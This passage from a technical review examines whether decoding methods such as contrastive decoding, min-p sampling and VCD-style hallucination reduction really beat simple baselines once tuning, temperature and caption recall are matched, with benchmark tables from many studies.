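| FSD-d | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 92.9 | 83.5 | 92.8 | 89.4 |
| Temperature sampling | 95.4 | 83.8 | 95.0 | 91.1 |

With a single setting for all tasks, contrastive decoding's lead over greedy decoding shrank from 14.4 points to 5.0 on the base model, and from 4.9 to 1.5 on the chat model. Much of the remaining lead on the base model may come from open-ended writing, where greedy decoding produces repetitive text.

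Temperature sampling lost even more on the base model, 11.6 points. Its best temperatures were between 0.1 and 0.4 for tasks with a right answer and 0.8 or 0.9 for open-ended writing, so the fixed setting of 0.6 suited neither. Shi and colleagues picked each fixed setting for its average on these same datasets, so someone choosing without those results would probably lose more.

### The effects of alignment and size

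The choice of method mattered less for aligned models. Shi and colleagues measured this with a relative spread, the standard deviation of the fourteen methods' scores divided by their average. The table gives the results for GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Relative spread | Gain from contrastive decoding over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.0% | 17.7% | 23.1% | 3.3 points |
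| Llama 2 13B | 15.4% | 33.4% | 18.7% | 4.6 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.4% | 63.9% | 11.9% | 6.5 points |
| 7B chat | 22.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% | 1.7 points |
| 13B chat | 33.1% | 39.7% | 4.1% | 2.1 points |
| 70B chat | 48.8% | 53.9% | 2.3% | 0.3 points |

Shi and colleagues conclude that decoding also matters less in larger models, but on GSM8K this depends on dividing the variation between methods by their average score. In percentage points, the gap between the best and worst methods grew from about 10 to about 26 as the base model got larger, while in the chat models it stayed between 5 and 7 at every size. The evidence that alignment makes decoding matter less is therefore much stronger than the evidence that size does.

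Aligned models are more confident than base models, which leaves less for a decoding method to change. On GSM8K, the average entropy of the next-token distribution was 1.05 for the 7B base model and 0.27 for its chat version. Greedy decoding's advantage over sampling also shrinks as confidence rises, by the earlier formula for yes/no questions. But some of the entropy difference may come from the prompts, which included eight worked examples for the base models and none for the chat models.

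### Contrast on newer instruction-tuned models

If alignment leaves less to gain from decoding methods, those that helped early models may do little for recent ones. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's written answers to TruthfulQA. The score is the share of answers that another language model judged both truthful and informative.

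On 100 questions, greedy decoding scored 59%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 and top-p sampling at 0.5 both scored 61%, while DoLa scored 58% and contrastive decoding 57%. Each point is one answer, so the test can rule out only large effects. Sun ran a few methods on all 817 questions, though not DoLa or contrastive decoding, and the results changed considerably. A small trained add-on that adjusts the logits raised the score by 1 point on the 100 questions but lowered it by 2 on the full set. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer raised the score by 12 points on the 100 questions and by 3.1 on the full set.

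In a separate sweep, Sun tried seven ways of choosing DoLa's early layer. All seven scored between 58% and 60%, compared with about 61% for greedy decoding. Picking the best of seven should have favoured DoLa, which makes its failure to beat greedy decoding more convincing. But Sun had to reimplement DoLa because the original code doesn't support Llama 3.

The result for contrastive decoding is less secure. As the contrast strength rose from 0.1 to 2, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42% and the combined score fell from 66% to 40%. The main comparison includes only a strength of 0.5, yet the combined score at 0.1 is higher than the 61% for the best simple baseline. Different questions or a different judge may explain this difference, but if the figures are comparable, tuning would have put contrastive decoding ahead.

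A method's rank can also change from one model to the next. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, measured how well a model's own uncertainty identifies its poor answers. On an entropy-based measure, contrastive decoding scored highest of nine methods with Llama 2 7B Chat, at 27.1 against 17.9 for greedy decoding. With an aligned Llama 3 8B, it scored 15.4, below greedy decoding's 22.4.

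### How extra settings raise the best score

Suppose a method has a true accuracy of 50% at every setting, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The expected best score then rises with the number of settings the researchers try.

| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 50.8% |
| 6 | 51.3% |
| 30 | 52.0% |
| 100 | 52.5% |

A method with 30 settings would appear 1.2 points better than an equally good one with three. If each score were the average of three runs with independent errors, the difference would fall to 0.7 points. The calculation assumes that errors at different settings are unrelated. In practice, all settings are tested on the same questions and share some of the error, so luck has a smaller effect. A longer search can also find settings that really are better, but then the gain reflects the extra search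 as well as the method.

With an error of this size, picking the best of five settings adds about 1.2 points by luck alone, close to the 1.4 that contrastive decoding gained on FActScore. Beam search had two settings, so luck would add only 0.6 of its 3.1 points. Luck may account for less than this suggests, because Shi and colleagues may have tuned for FActScore together with AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The settings they list for the two are almost identical.

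### Min-p with an equal search

Nguyen and colleagues' paper on min-p was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They claimed that min-p produced better and more varied text than other samplers and scored higher on benchmarks. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, June 2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not support these claims.

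To test the benchmark claim, they ran GSM8K on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They compared min-p, top-p, top-k and plain sampling at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, using three random seeds. They also tried six settings each for min-p, top-p and top-k, which gave each of these methods 186 combinations of temperature and setting. Plain sampling had only 31 because temperature is its only setting.

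To compare the samplers after equal amounts of tuning, Schaeffer and colleagues used a best-of-N procedure:

1. They averaged the score of each combination over the three seeds.
2. They drew N of a sampler's combinations at random, with N between 1 and 100.
3. They kept the highest score among those N.
4. They repeated the draw 150 times and averaged the results.

This estimates the score a researcher could expect after trying N combinations of each sampler. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others.

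They also subtracted the best score of any other sampler from min-p's best. This comparison is less fair, because min-p had N attempts while its three rivals had up to 3N between them. In the example with a 1-point error, six attempts against eighteen would put min-p about half a point behind even if all the samplers were equally good. This imbalance partly explains why min-p matched or trailed the best alternative, but it doesn't affect the first analysis.

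Both analyses compare samplers by the best scores they can reach. Many of the models scored highest at low temperatures, where all four samplers choose nearly the same tokens, so the results provide little evidence about which sampler works best when a task needs a high temperature.

Min-p's developers objected that the sweep had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues had taken the command from the developers' public notebook, but they repeated the sweep with the standard format. Min-p then scored higher on 2 of 12 models, and the overall result stayed the same.

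Unequal tuning also affected a comparison in which a language model judged creative writing. Min-p was tested with about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p won 52.0% of its comparisons with a fixed reference sampler and top-p won 50.1%, but they used the higher of two results for min-p and the lower of two for top-p. The higher results were 52.0% for min-p and 50.4% for top-p, and the lower results were 50.1% for both.

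### The human ratings

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate the quality and diversity of stories written at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. They reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p, based on a single statistical test of the pooled ratings. The pool included ratings for top-p at 0.1, a threshold so low that it nearly always leaves only the most likely token. They also left the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data, out of the paper.

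Schaeffer and colleagues analysed the condition meant to produce more diverse text. They compared min-p with two other samplers on two measures at three temperatures, testing each of the twelve comparisons separately. Min-p's lead was significant at the usual 5% level in five of them. But twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one such result when there is no real difference. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.4%. At that level, min-p's lead was significant in only one test, for quality against plain sampling at temperature 3.

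The correction is strict, and min-p's average rating was higher in all twelve comparisons, so the ratings are compatible with a small advantage that 53 raters were too few to confirm. But they don't support the claim that min-p was better in every setting, and the twelve results aren't independent, because the same people rated all the samplers.

In response, the min-p researchers added the missing ratings to their table and ran a second study. Its new raters read complete stories, had more time and followed a different scoring guide, and the study ran top-p at 0.9 and 0.95. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p led only in conditions where its own ratings were lower than in other conditions. The min-p researchers also withdrew their claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. That figure had come from a text search with many false matches.

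Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that all the samplers perform about equally after the same amount of tuning, but say this needs more research. They also acknowledge weak evidence that min-p can help at high temperatures.

### Where cut-offs help

More recent experiments support that exception. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 on 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on many subjects. With plain sampling, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10.

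Cut-offs helped only once higher temperatures had started to lower accuracy. La Rosa tested them on six of the steadier models, and no cut-off clearly improved on plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but the test had so few questions that the true gain could be as large as 9. On the fragile models tested with cut-offs, every cut-off raised accuracy at temperature 1.3, and the best one brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

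The cut-offs mostly prevented broken text, which is a different problem from hallucination. In the fragile models, the share of MMLU-Pro responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, while the share with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. Claude Fable 5.1 labelled a sample of the responses. Among the sampled Llama 3.1 responses that hit the length limit, it classed all those at 1.3 as degenerate and all those at 0.7 as coherent but unfinished.

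One model, Llama 3.1 8B, had already lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro at temperature 1, a common default. Min-p improved its score at that temperature by about 11 points. For a model like this, a cut-off could produce a large gain over direct sampling even without contrastive decoding.

In November 2026, three of the min-p authors and their co-authors published a study whose findings agree with much of this. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on long texts and coding tasks. It reports that most samplers perform about the same at temperature 1 and differ widely above it. The table shows the results of one test, in which a coding agent based on Qwen3.5-9B tried to fix 50 real software problems. It also shows how many tokens each method typically kept at each step, measured separately while ten models wrote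 long texts.

| Sampler | Tokens kept, temperature 1 | Tokens kept, temperature 2 | Problems solved, temperature 1 | Problems solved, temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | all | all | 46% | 0% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 | 46% | 0% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 46% | 48% |
| Top-nσ, 1 | 1 | 1 | 52% | 52% |

Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest one. Temperature divides the logits and their standard deviation by the same number, so it doesn't change which tokens are kept. Top-p and min-p keep more tokens as temperature rises because both normally apply temperature before the cut-off. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) also avoids this growth, by sorting the logits and cutting at the steepest relative drop. At a temperature of 10, top-k, top-p and min-p scored close to zero on mathematics and reasoning problems,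 while top-nσ and min-k kept working. However, Ding and colleagues gave each rival method only one setting, and 10 is far above the temperatures people normally use.

Roush and colleagues checked whether better tuning would prevent the collapse. They tried 22 settings at seven temperatures on eight models and had a language model rate the text from 1 to 10. With min-p at 0.02, quality collapsed above a temperature of 1.3. With min-p at 0.1, quality held up to a temperature of 1.6, and with min-p at 0.3, the text still scored above 4 at a temperature of 2.5. Every top-p setting scored below 1.5 at a temperature of 1.6. Tuning min-p can therefore raise the temperature at which quality collapses, but a stricter cut-off also removes more variety at ordinary temperatures.

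Reversing the two steps worked better. When Roush and colleagues filtered the tokens at temperature 1 and only then applied the higher temperature, min-p kept its quality up to a temperature of 3. Contrastive methods that filter the original probabilities in this way should also keep their quality at higher temperatures.

Their retrieval test comes closer to measuring hallucination. They hid 16 numbered entries in long novels and asked the model for the value of each. At temperature 1, the samplers performed about equally at every length. At temperature 1.5, with a million tokens of text, min-p retrieved 73% of the values, top-p 59% and plain sampling 48%. The model's predictions were less certain in longer texts, so sampling without a strict cut-off produced more wrong digits.

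Most of these gains are over another sampler at the same high temperature. The coding agent solved 48% of the problems with min-p at temperature 1.5 and 46% at temperature 1, a difference of one problem, so lowering the temperature would have worked about as well. Top-nσ typically keeps a single token, so at least half of its choices match greedy decoding at any temperature.

A higher temperature is mainly useful for drawing several different answers. When Shi and colleagues took a majority vote over 20 answers to each GSM8K problem, the chat model scored 34.0% at a temperature of 0.5, the best temperature for single answers, and 36.9% at 0.9. Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mixture of temperatures across repeated attempts beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Much of that advantage disappeared when they tuned the single temperature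 to the number of attempts.

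## Newer methods: gains over greedy decoding, lost detail and transfer to other tasks

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 report larger gains than VCD, ICD and SID, and at least one clearly reduces hallucination in captions compared with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so less randomness can't explain that result. But a captioning method can make fewer mistakes by naming fewer objects, and many papers don't report enough to rule this out.

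### A causal framework tested with greedy decoding

The June 2026 paper *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* describes a method called Fox. Each attention layer in a language model has several heads, which weight the earlier tokens differently. Fox identifies heads that attend strongly to the system prompt (standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant") but spread their attention thinly across the image. It then runs the model a second time with these heads suppressed in the early and middle layers.

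Fox then adds the second pass's logits to the original logits instead of subtracting them, because the second pass is meant to be more reliable. It multiplies the second pass's logits by 2 when the two passes largely agree. When they differ more, the multiplier is smaller and equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them.

Adding the logits also reduces randomness. If both passes gave the same logits, the sum would be three times the original, equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.33. The main experiments used top-p sampling, so their results could reflect either this effect or better grounding. An appendix repeats the tests on LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. The POPE figures below are averages over the random, popular and adversarial questions.

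| LLaVA-1.5 | Top-p | Top-p with Fox | Greedy | Greedy with Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy | 81.5% | 86.0% | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| CHAIR-S | 57.6% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 42.6% |
| CHAIR-I | 17.2% | 12.9% | 15.4% | 12.2% |

With greedy decoding, Fox's gain on POPE shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.5, but its reduction in CHAIR-S falls only from 11.2 points to 8.3. Most of the improvement in captions therefore doesn't depend on the sampler.

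The remaining POPE gain could come from a shift towards "no". On the adversarial questions, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that Fox lowered the yes rate from 60% to 51%. The false-yes rate fell from 31% to 19% and recall from 89% to 84%. A constant push towards "no" might have done as well, but the paper doesn't test this. Suppressing the selected heads did give better POPE scores than suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

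It is less clear whether Fox's captions lose detail, because the greedy results don't include recall. In one printed example, a sampled caption of about 120 words mentions a woman on a bench, potted plants, a handbag, cars and a truck. Fox's caption of the same picture has about 70 words and mentions the woman on the bench and some trees, but leaves out the potted plants, handbag, cars and truck. However, GPT-4V, which was told to count only accurate details, rated Fox's captions of 50 images as more detailed than the ordinary ones, at 6.19 out of 10 compared with 5.82.

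Fox's results may also depend on the number format. Fox suppresses a head by subtracting a large constant from its attention scores. This would have no effect in exact arithmetic, so the method relies on rounding errors at low precision to blur the differences between scores.

### CRoPS and ONLY

Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) observe in *CRoPS* that removing the image changes a model's predictions less as a caption gets longer, because the text already written carries much of the information. A contrast pass without the image therefore becomes too similar to the original pass to be useful. CRoPS subtracts two contrast passes. One keeps only the least-attended image tokens, as SID does. The other has no image and keeps only the least-attended text tokens.

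The contrast strength of the first pass stays at 1. For the second, it grows with the number of tokens already written, t:

strength = e^(0.02t) − 1

This gives 0.5 at token 20, 1.7 at token 50 and 6.4 at token 100. If both contrast passes produced logits half as large as the originals, the effective temperature would fall from 0.67 at the start of a caption to 0.21 at token 100. CRoPS may therefore be close to greedy decoding late in a caption, where hallucinations are most frequent.

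| Model | CHAIR-S, top-p | CHAIR-S, CRoPS | Recall, top-p | Recall, CRoPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.0% | 39.5% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.2% | 38.5% | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 37.4% | 33.2% | 66.3% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 33.2% | 26.9% | 68.1% | 67.4% |

Recall, the share of annotated objects that the captions mention, hardly changed, so CRoPS did not reduce hallucination by leaving out real objects. Anand and colleagues also varied what the contrast pass contained. With the image removed, keeping the least-attended text tokens gave a CHAIR-S of 43.2%, while removing the same number of text tokens at random gave 50.7%.

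The CRoPS experiments included neither greedy decoding nor sampling with only a cut-off. The nearest control is beam search with five candidates, which reached 50.7% on captions from LLaVA-1.5 7B. Other studies have measured between 46% and 51% for greedy decoding on that model, so CRoPS would probably beat greedy decoding on captions. It probably wouldn't do so on POPE. There, CRoPS raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on the MSCOCO questions from 81.7% to 83.9%, which is below the 84.8% that Li, Shi and colleagues measured for greedy decoding.

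*ONLY* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds about 7% to the running time, whereas VCD doubles it. It gets its second set of logits from one altered attention layer instead of a second run. In that layer, it switches off the heads whose attention is spread widely over the image compared with the text. The remaining heads should show what the model would write if it relied more on language.

If the two sets of probabilities differ clearly, ONLY subtracts the second set of logits with a contrast strength of 1. If they are similar, it adds three times the second set to the original. If the two sets were identical, this would multiply the original logits by four, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.25. ONLY also applies the plausibility cut-off at 0.1. Both the lower temperature and the cut-off make sampling less random, and the baseline is direct sampling, so ONLY's gains could come partly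 from reduced randomness.

With ONLY, CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 55.0% to 49.8% with a limit of 128 tokens, and from 26.2% to 20.0% with a limit of 64. The main POPE and CHAIR tables don't include greedy decoding or the plausibility cut-off on its own, and the caption results don't include recall.

An ablation suggests that the choice of heads makes little difference to accuracy on POPE. Wan and colleagues tried four other ways to produce the second set of logits, such as deleting all attention to the image or doubling attention to the text. Average POPE accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 84.0% and 84.4% with these variants, and to 84.9% with ONLY's design. Greedy decoding alone reaches about the same accuracy in other studies. The design mattered more for captions, where the variants reduced CHAIR-S by between half and four fifths as much as ONLY did.

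Several other recent papers lack a matched baseline. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026), in *Mask What Matters*, replace VCD's noise with a mask over the most prominent part of the picture. They raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on random POPE questions from 84.7% to 89.5%, but compared it only with "regular" decoding and two other methods. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) combines its own method with greedy decoding, VCD with top-p sampling and two others with beam search, so its comparison can't separate the effects of the methods from those of the decoding strategies they were paired with. *HaloProbe* (2026) avoids this problem by testing its method separately with greedy decoding, beam search and top-p sampling.

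### How captions improve by leaving things out

Suppose a picture contains ten annotated objects and a model names eight different objects in its caption. The model starts with the objects that are easiest to see, so each of the first five has a 4% chance of being wrong and each of the last three has a 20% chance. A second method uses the same model but stops after five objects.

| Caption | Expected real objects | Expected invented objects | CHAIR-I | CHAIR-S | Recall |
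|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight objects | 7.2 | 0.8 | 10% | 58% | 72% |
| First five objects | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4% | 18% | 48% |

The shorter captions score far better on both CHAIR measures, though the model recognises no more objects than before. Only recall reflects the lost detail. CHAIR-S is especially sensitive to the number of objects mentioned, because a single mistake counts against the whole caption. If each mention independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, cutting captions from eight mentions to five would lower CHAIR-S from 57% to 41%, while CHAIR-I stayed at 10%.

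In Anand and colleagues' tests on Qwen2-VL, ClearSight, a method that strengthens attention to the image, reduced CHAIR-S from 33.2% to 13.5%, the lowest score for that model, but recall fell from 68.1% to 38.2%. CHAIR-I rose slightly, from 8.0% to 8.7%, so the objects the model still mentioned were no more reliable than before.

*FADE* (2026) found a similar loss with VISTA, the method from Li, Shi and colleagues that adjusts internal activations. With greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, VISTA cut CHAIR-S from 49.8% to 19.2%, but it also cut recall from 80.6% to 62.6%. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) found that VTI, another method that adjusts activations, loses detail because it makes the end-of-text token more likely, so captions end too soon.

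FADE weakens the model's feed-forward layers, which store much of what it learned from text. It lowered both CHAIR measures compared with greedy decoding on all three models tested. The largest gain was on InstructBLIP, where CHAIR-I fell from 38.5% to 14.0% with a recall of 72.9%. But the 38.5% baseline is more than twice the level other studies report for InstructBLIP, so some of the gain may come from an unusually poor starting point.

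Some papers report F1 instead of recall, which can hide lost detail because mentioning fewer invented objects offsets mentioning fewer real ones. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) applies its method to greedy decoding and cuts LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 47.9% to 24.2%, with only a small loss in F1. Its F1 averaged 75.5% over three length limits, which implies a recall of about 63% if about 6% of mentions are wrong. The shortest limit, 64 tokens, partly explains the low recall, but reporting recall directly would show how much detail the method removed.

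### Six methods on three models

In September 2026, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, measured this trade-off for VCD and five other methods:

- M3ID removes the image from its contrast pass, and the contrast gets stronger as the caption grows.
- AGLA adds the logits from a second image that keeps only the regions relevant to the prompt.
- CAAC rebalances the attention given to image tokens.
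- CEI inserts a summary of the context into one of the model's layers.
- AFTER shifts the output of 64 attention heads.

They tested LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, all with 7 billion parameters, against greedy decoding. The models described 500 MSCOCO images in detail.

| Decoding | LLaVA-NeXT: CHAIR-S | Recall | LLaVA-1.5: CHAIR-S | Recall | InstructBLIP: CHAIR-S | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
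| Greedy | 33.0% | 64.7% | 46.6% | 79.6% | 50.8% | 75.7% |
| VCD | 42.6% | 69.9% | 53.8% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 74.8% |
| M3ID | 40.8% | 65.2% | 56.2% | 82.2% | 69.8% | 74.0% |
| AGLA | 29.6% | 59.4% | 55.2% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 72.4% |
| CAAC | 30.0% | 64.8% | 38.2% | 74.4% | 38.6% | 72.8% |
| CEI | 30.6% | 64.5% | 31.0% | 68.6% | 30.4% | 69.2% |
| AFTER | 25.8% | 62.9% | 39.6% | 76.5% | 30.6% | 69.4% |

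Fazli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between CHAIR-S and recall and, on AMBER's captions, a correlation of 0.70 between the share of responses with a hallucination and the share of annotated objects mentioned. Methods that hallucinated less tended to mention fewer real objects.

Both figures match the seven LLaVA-NeXT results alone. With so few points, a correlation must exceed 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. For CHAIR, the same calculation gives correlations of 0.90 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 on InstructBLIP, which supports the claim. For AMBER, it gives 0.77 on LLaVA-1.5 but 0.20 on InstructBLIP, where AGLA lowered the hallucination rate from 38.2% to 35.1% and reduced coverage by only 0.1 points.

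CAAC and CEI were the only methods that reduced CHAIR-S while keeping recall, and they did so only on LLaVA-NeXT. There, CAAC produced 15 fewer captions with hallucinated objects and CEI 12 fewer, both within the margin of error. CEI also raised CHAIR-I on that model from 9.1% to 9.8%. On the other two models, both methods reduced hallucination much more but lost between 3 and 11 points of recall.

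VCD and M3ID produced more hallucination than greedy decoding on all three models. On both LLaVA models, their captions also included more of the real objects (higher recall), which Fazli and colleagues attribute to over-description. Recall didn't always rise with caption length. VCD's captions for LLaVA-NeXT averaged 171 tokens, compared with 173 for greedy decoding, yet recall rose by five points. AFTER's captions for the same model averaged 216 tokens but included fewer real objects. InstructBLIP was an exception to the trade-off, since M3ID increased its hallucination by 19 points and also lowered its recall.

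The M3ID results may reflect an extreme setting. Anand and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both give M3ID's contrast strength as e^(lambda × t) − 1, with lambda = 0.02. Fazli and colleagues used 0.2, the default in the code they adapted. If that code uses the same formula, the strength at token 20 was about 54 instead of 0.5. AGLA's code samples at temperature 1 by default, so randomness may have added to its hallucinations. The VCD result is more secure, because *FADE* and Bendre and colleagues also report that VCD raised CHAIR-S over greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5.

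### Comparing methods at the same recall

Losing some recall doesn't prove that a method only makes the model more cautious. CHAIR-I and recall together give a rough estimate of what the captions gained and lost:

invented objects per 100 real ones in the image = 100 × recall × CHAIR-I / (1 − CHAIR-I)

These figures assume that each object is mentioned once. With greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, the captions mentioned 79.6 of every 100 real objects and added 13.8 invented ones. With CEI, they mentioned 68.6 and added 7.2, so CEI removed 11.0 real objects and 6.6 invented ones. AFTER removed 3.1 real objects and 4.9 invented ones. Deleting mentions at random would have removed almost six real objects for every invented one, so both methods removed a larger share of the invented objects than of the real ones.

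Random deletion is an easy standard to beat, however, because objects mentioned late in a caption are less reliable. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) sets a harder standard by cutting off a model's ordinary captions at different points, which gives a curve of CHAIR-I against recall. A method improves on the model's own captions only if its CHAIR-I is below the curve at the same recall.

VCD with greedy decoding did not beat simply stopping captions early. For the base model, its CHAIR-I was 0.8 points above the early-stopping curve (interval −0.7 to 2.6), so the difference could be chance. For RLAIF-V, a model trained with AI feedback to hallucinate less, it was 1.8 points above the curve (interval 0.9 to 2.5), so stopping captions early would have given the same recall with fewer mistakes. A similar test of CEI, CAAC and AFTER would show whether their selectivity comes from better grounding.

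*Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) reports an exception to the trade-off. On five recent models, its method lowered both CHAIR measures and raised recall in all ten combinations of model and length limit tested. The baseline is "regular" decoding. If that means direct sampling, as it did for Leng and colleagues, less randomness could explain part of the improvement in both CHAIR and recall. On LLaVA-1.5, Fazli and colleagues' greedy captions had a lower CHAIR-S than Anand and colleagues' sampled captions (46.6% against 57.0%) and a higher recall (79.6% against 75.0%).

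The ranking of the six methods that Fazli and colleagues compared is also uncertain because they tuned the methods unequally. They kept the default settings for most methods, including on models that the original designers hadn't tested, but used separate settings for CEI on each of the three models. Fazli and colleagues also developed CEI and CAAC themselves, although these two methods had mixed results. AFTER learned its adjustments from AMBER data, which may have helped it on that benchmark. Each score comes from a single run, and larger models might respond differently.

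### Results on MMStar and other general tests

A method that helps a model use the image better should also help it answer questions about charts, diagrams and scenes. Fazli and colleagues tested this on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that a model shouldn't be able to answer without the image. The questions are split evenly across six categories, and random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

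| Decoding | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 33.6% | 32.8% | 32.0% |
| VCD | 35.2% | 32.7% | 28.5% |
| M3ID | 33.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| AGLA | 32.9% | 31.3% | 33.8% |
| CAAC | 33.5% | 32.5% | 29.9% |
| CEI | 33.7% | 31.4% | 28.3% |
| AFTER | 33.1% | 32.4% | 33.1% |

No method raised the average on more than one of the three models, and CAAC raised it on none. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The only differences larger than two standard errors are the losses of VCD and CEI on InstructBLIP, if the runs count as separate samples.

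Gains in one category usually came with losses in another. AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points but lowered its science and technology score by 10.4. AFTER raised InstructBLIP's score in coarse perception (such as recognising the type of scene) by 7.2 points but lowered its mathematics score by 4.4. Scores for fine-grained perception, which depends on small details, fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of method and model.

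The mathematics and science scores are a poor measure of these models' ability. With AGLA, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 19.6% to 26.0% in mathematics, which is about the level of guessing, and fell from 25.2% to 14.8% in science, which is well below it. A model that had only lost its knowledge of science should still score about 25% by guessing, so AGLA may have changed which letter the model tends to choose or how often it gives a valid answer. The results show that the methods don't reliably improve general ability, but they are weaker evidence that the methods damage reasoning.

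Wan and colleagues also found both gains and losses on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills. ONLY raised LLaVA-1.5's overall score from 26.1 to 32.8 but lowered its mathematics score from 11.5 to 3.8. Every method's mathematics score is a multiple of about 3.8, which suggests that the test has 26 mathematics questions and that the drop represents just two of them.

Anand and colleagues found a more consistent loss on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images. Qwen2-VL scored 56.9% with ordinary top-p sampling, and all seven methods they tested lowered its score, to between 52.0% and 55.6%. CRoPS lowered it the least, and it raised the scores of two models with much lower baselines, LLaVA-1.5 (from 27.4% to 28.9%) and LLaVA-NeXT (from 34.8% to 38.0%). Qwen2-VL's losses are measured against sampling, so a stronger greedy baseline can't explain them.

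## What the experiments have in common and how to run a matched comparison

None of the main studies includes all the runs needed to tell whether a weak baseline could explain its results. The table compares the studies.

| Study | Models | Tests | Baseline | Main controls run | Main controls missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues (VCD) | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL | POPE, MME | Direct sampling | Greedy decoding on one question set; five runs | Cut-off only; matched push towards "yes" |
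| Yin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat | POPE, MME, captions | Greedy and direct sampling | Cut-off only; forced "yes" | Tuned temperature; spread between runs |
| Bendre and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 | POPE, CHAIR, LLaVA-Bench | Greedy and direct sampling | Cut-off only; constant shift; noise | Tuned temperature; contrast without cut-off; recall |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP | CONCOR, POPE, AMBER | Sampling | Contrast without cut-off; answers fixed and broken | Greedy; cut-off only; tuned temperature |
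| Fazli and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP | CHAIR, AMBER, MMStar | Greedy | Recall; length | One sampler for all methods; cut-off only; several runs |
| *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Shikra | POPE, CHAIR, MME | Top-p | Greedy rerun on one model; random heads | Constant shift; recall under greedy decoding |
| Anand and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL | CHAIR, AMBER, POPE | Top-p | Recall; three runs; random text tokens | Greedy; cut-off only |
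| Wan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL | POPE, CHAIR, MME | Direct sampling | Two length limits; other sources of contrast | Greedy; cut-off only; caption recall |
| Da Silva and colleagues (DoLa) | Ten text models | TruthfulQA, FACTOR | Ordinary scoring | With and without softmax; length bonus | Held-out tuning; written answers |
| Shi, Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 | FActScore, GSM8K and others | Greedy | One setting for all tasks | Confidence intervals; repetition penalty for DoLa |
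| Schaeffer and colleagues | Nine text models | GSM8K | Plain, top-p and top-k sampling | Equal tuning; three seeds | Other benchmarks |

In most of the visual studies, greedy decoding produced fewer hallucinations than direct sampling. Three of them also added VCD to greedy decoding for captions, and CHAIR-S rose by 3.8 points in Yin and colleagues' tests, 5.0 in Bendre and colleagues' and 3.7 in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*. SID lowered CHAIR-S in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* but raised it in the other two studies.

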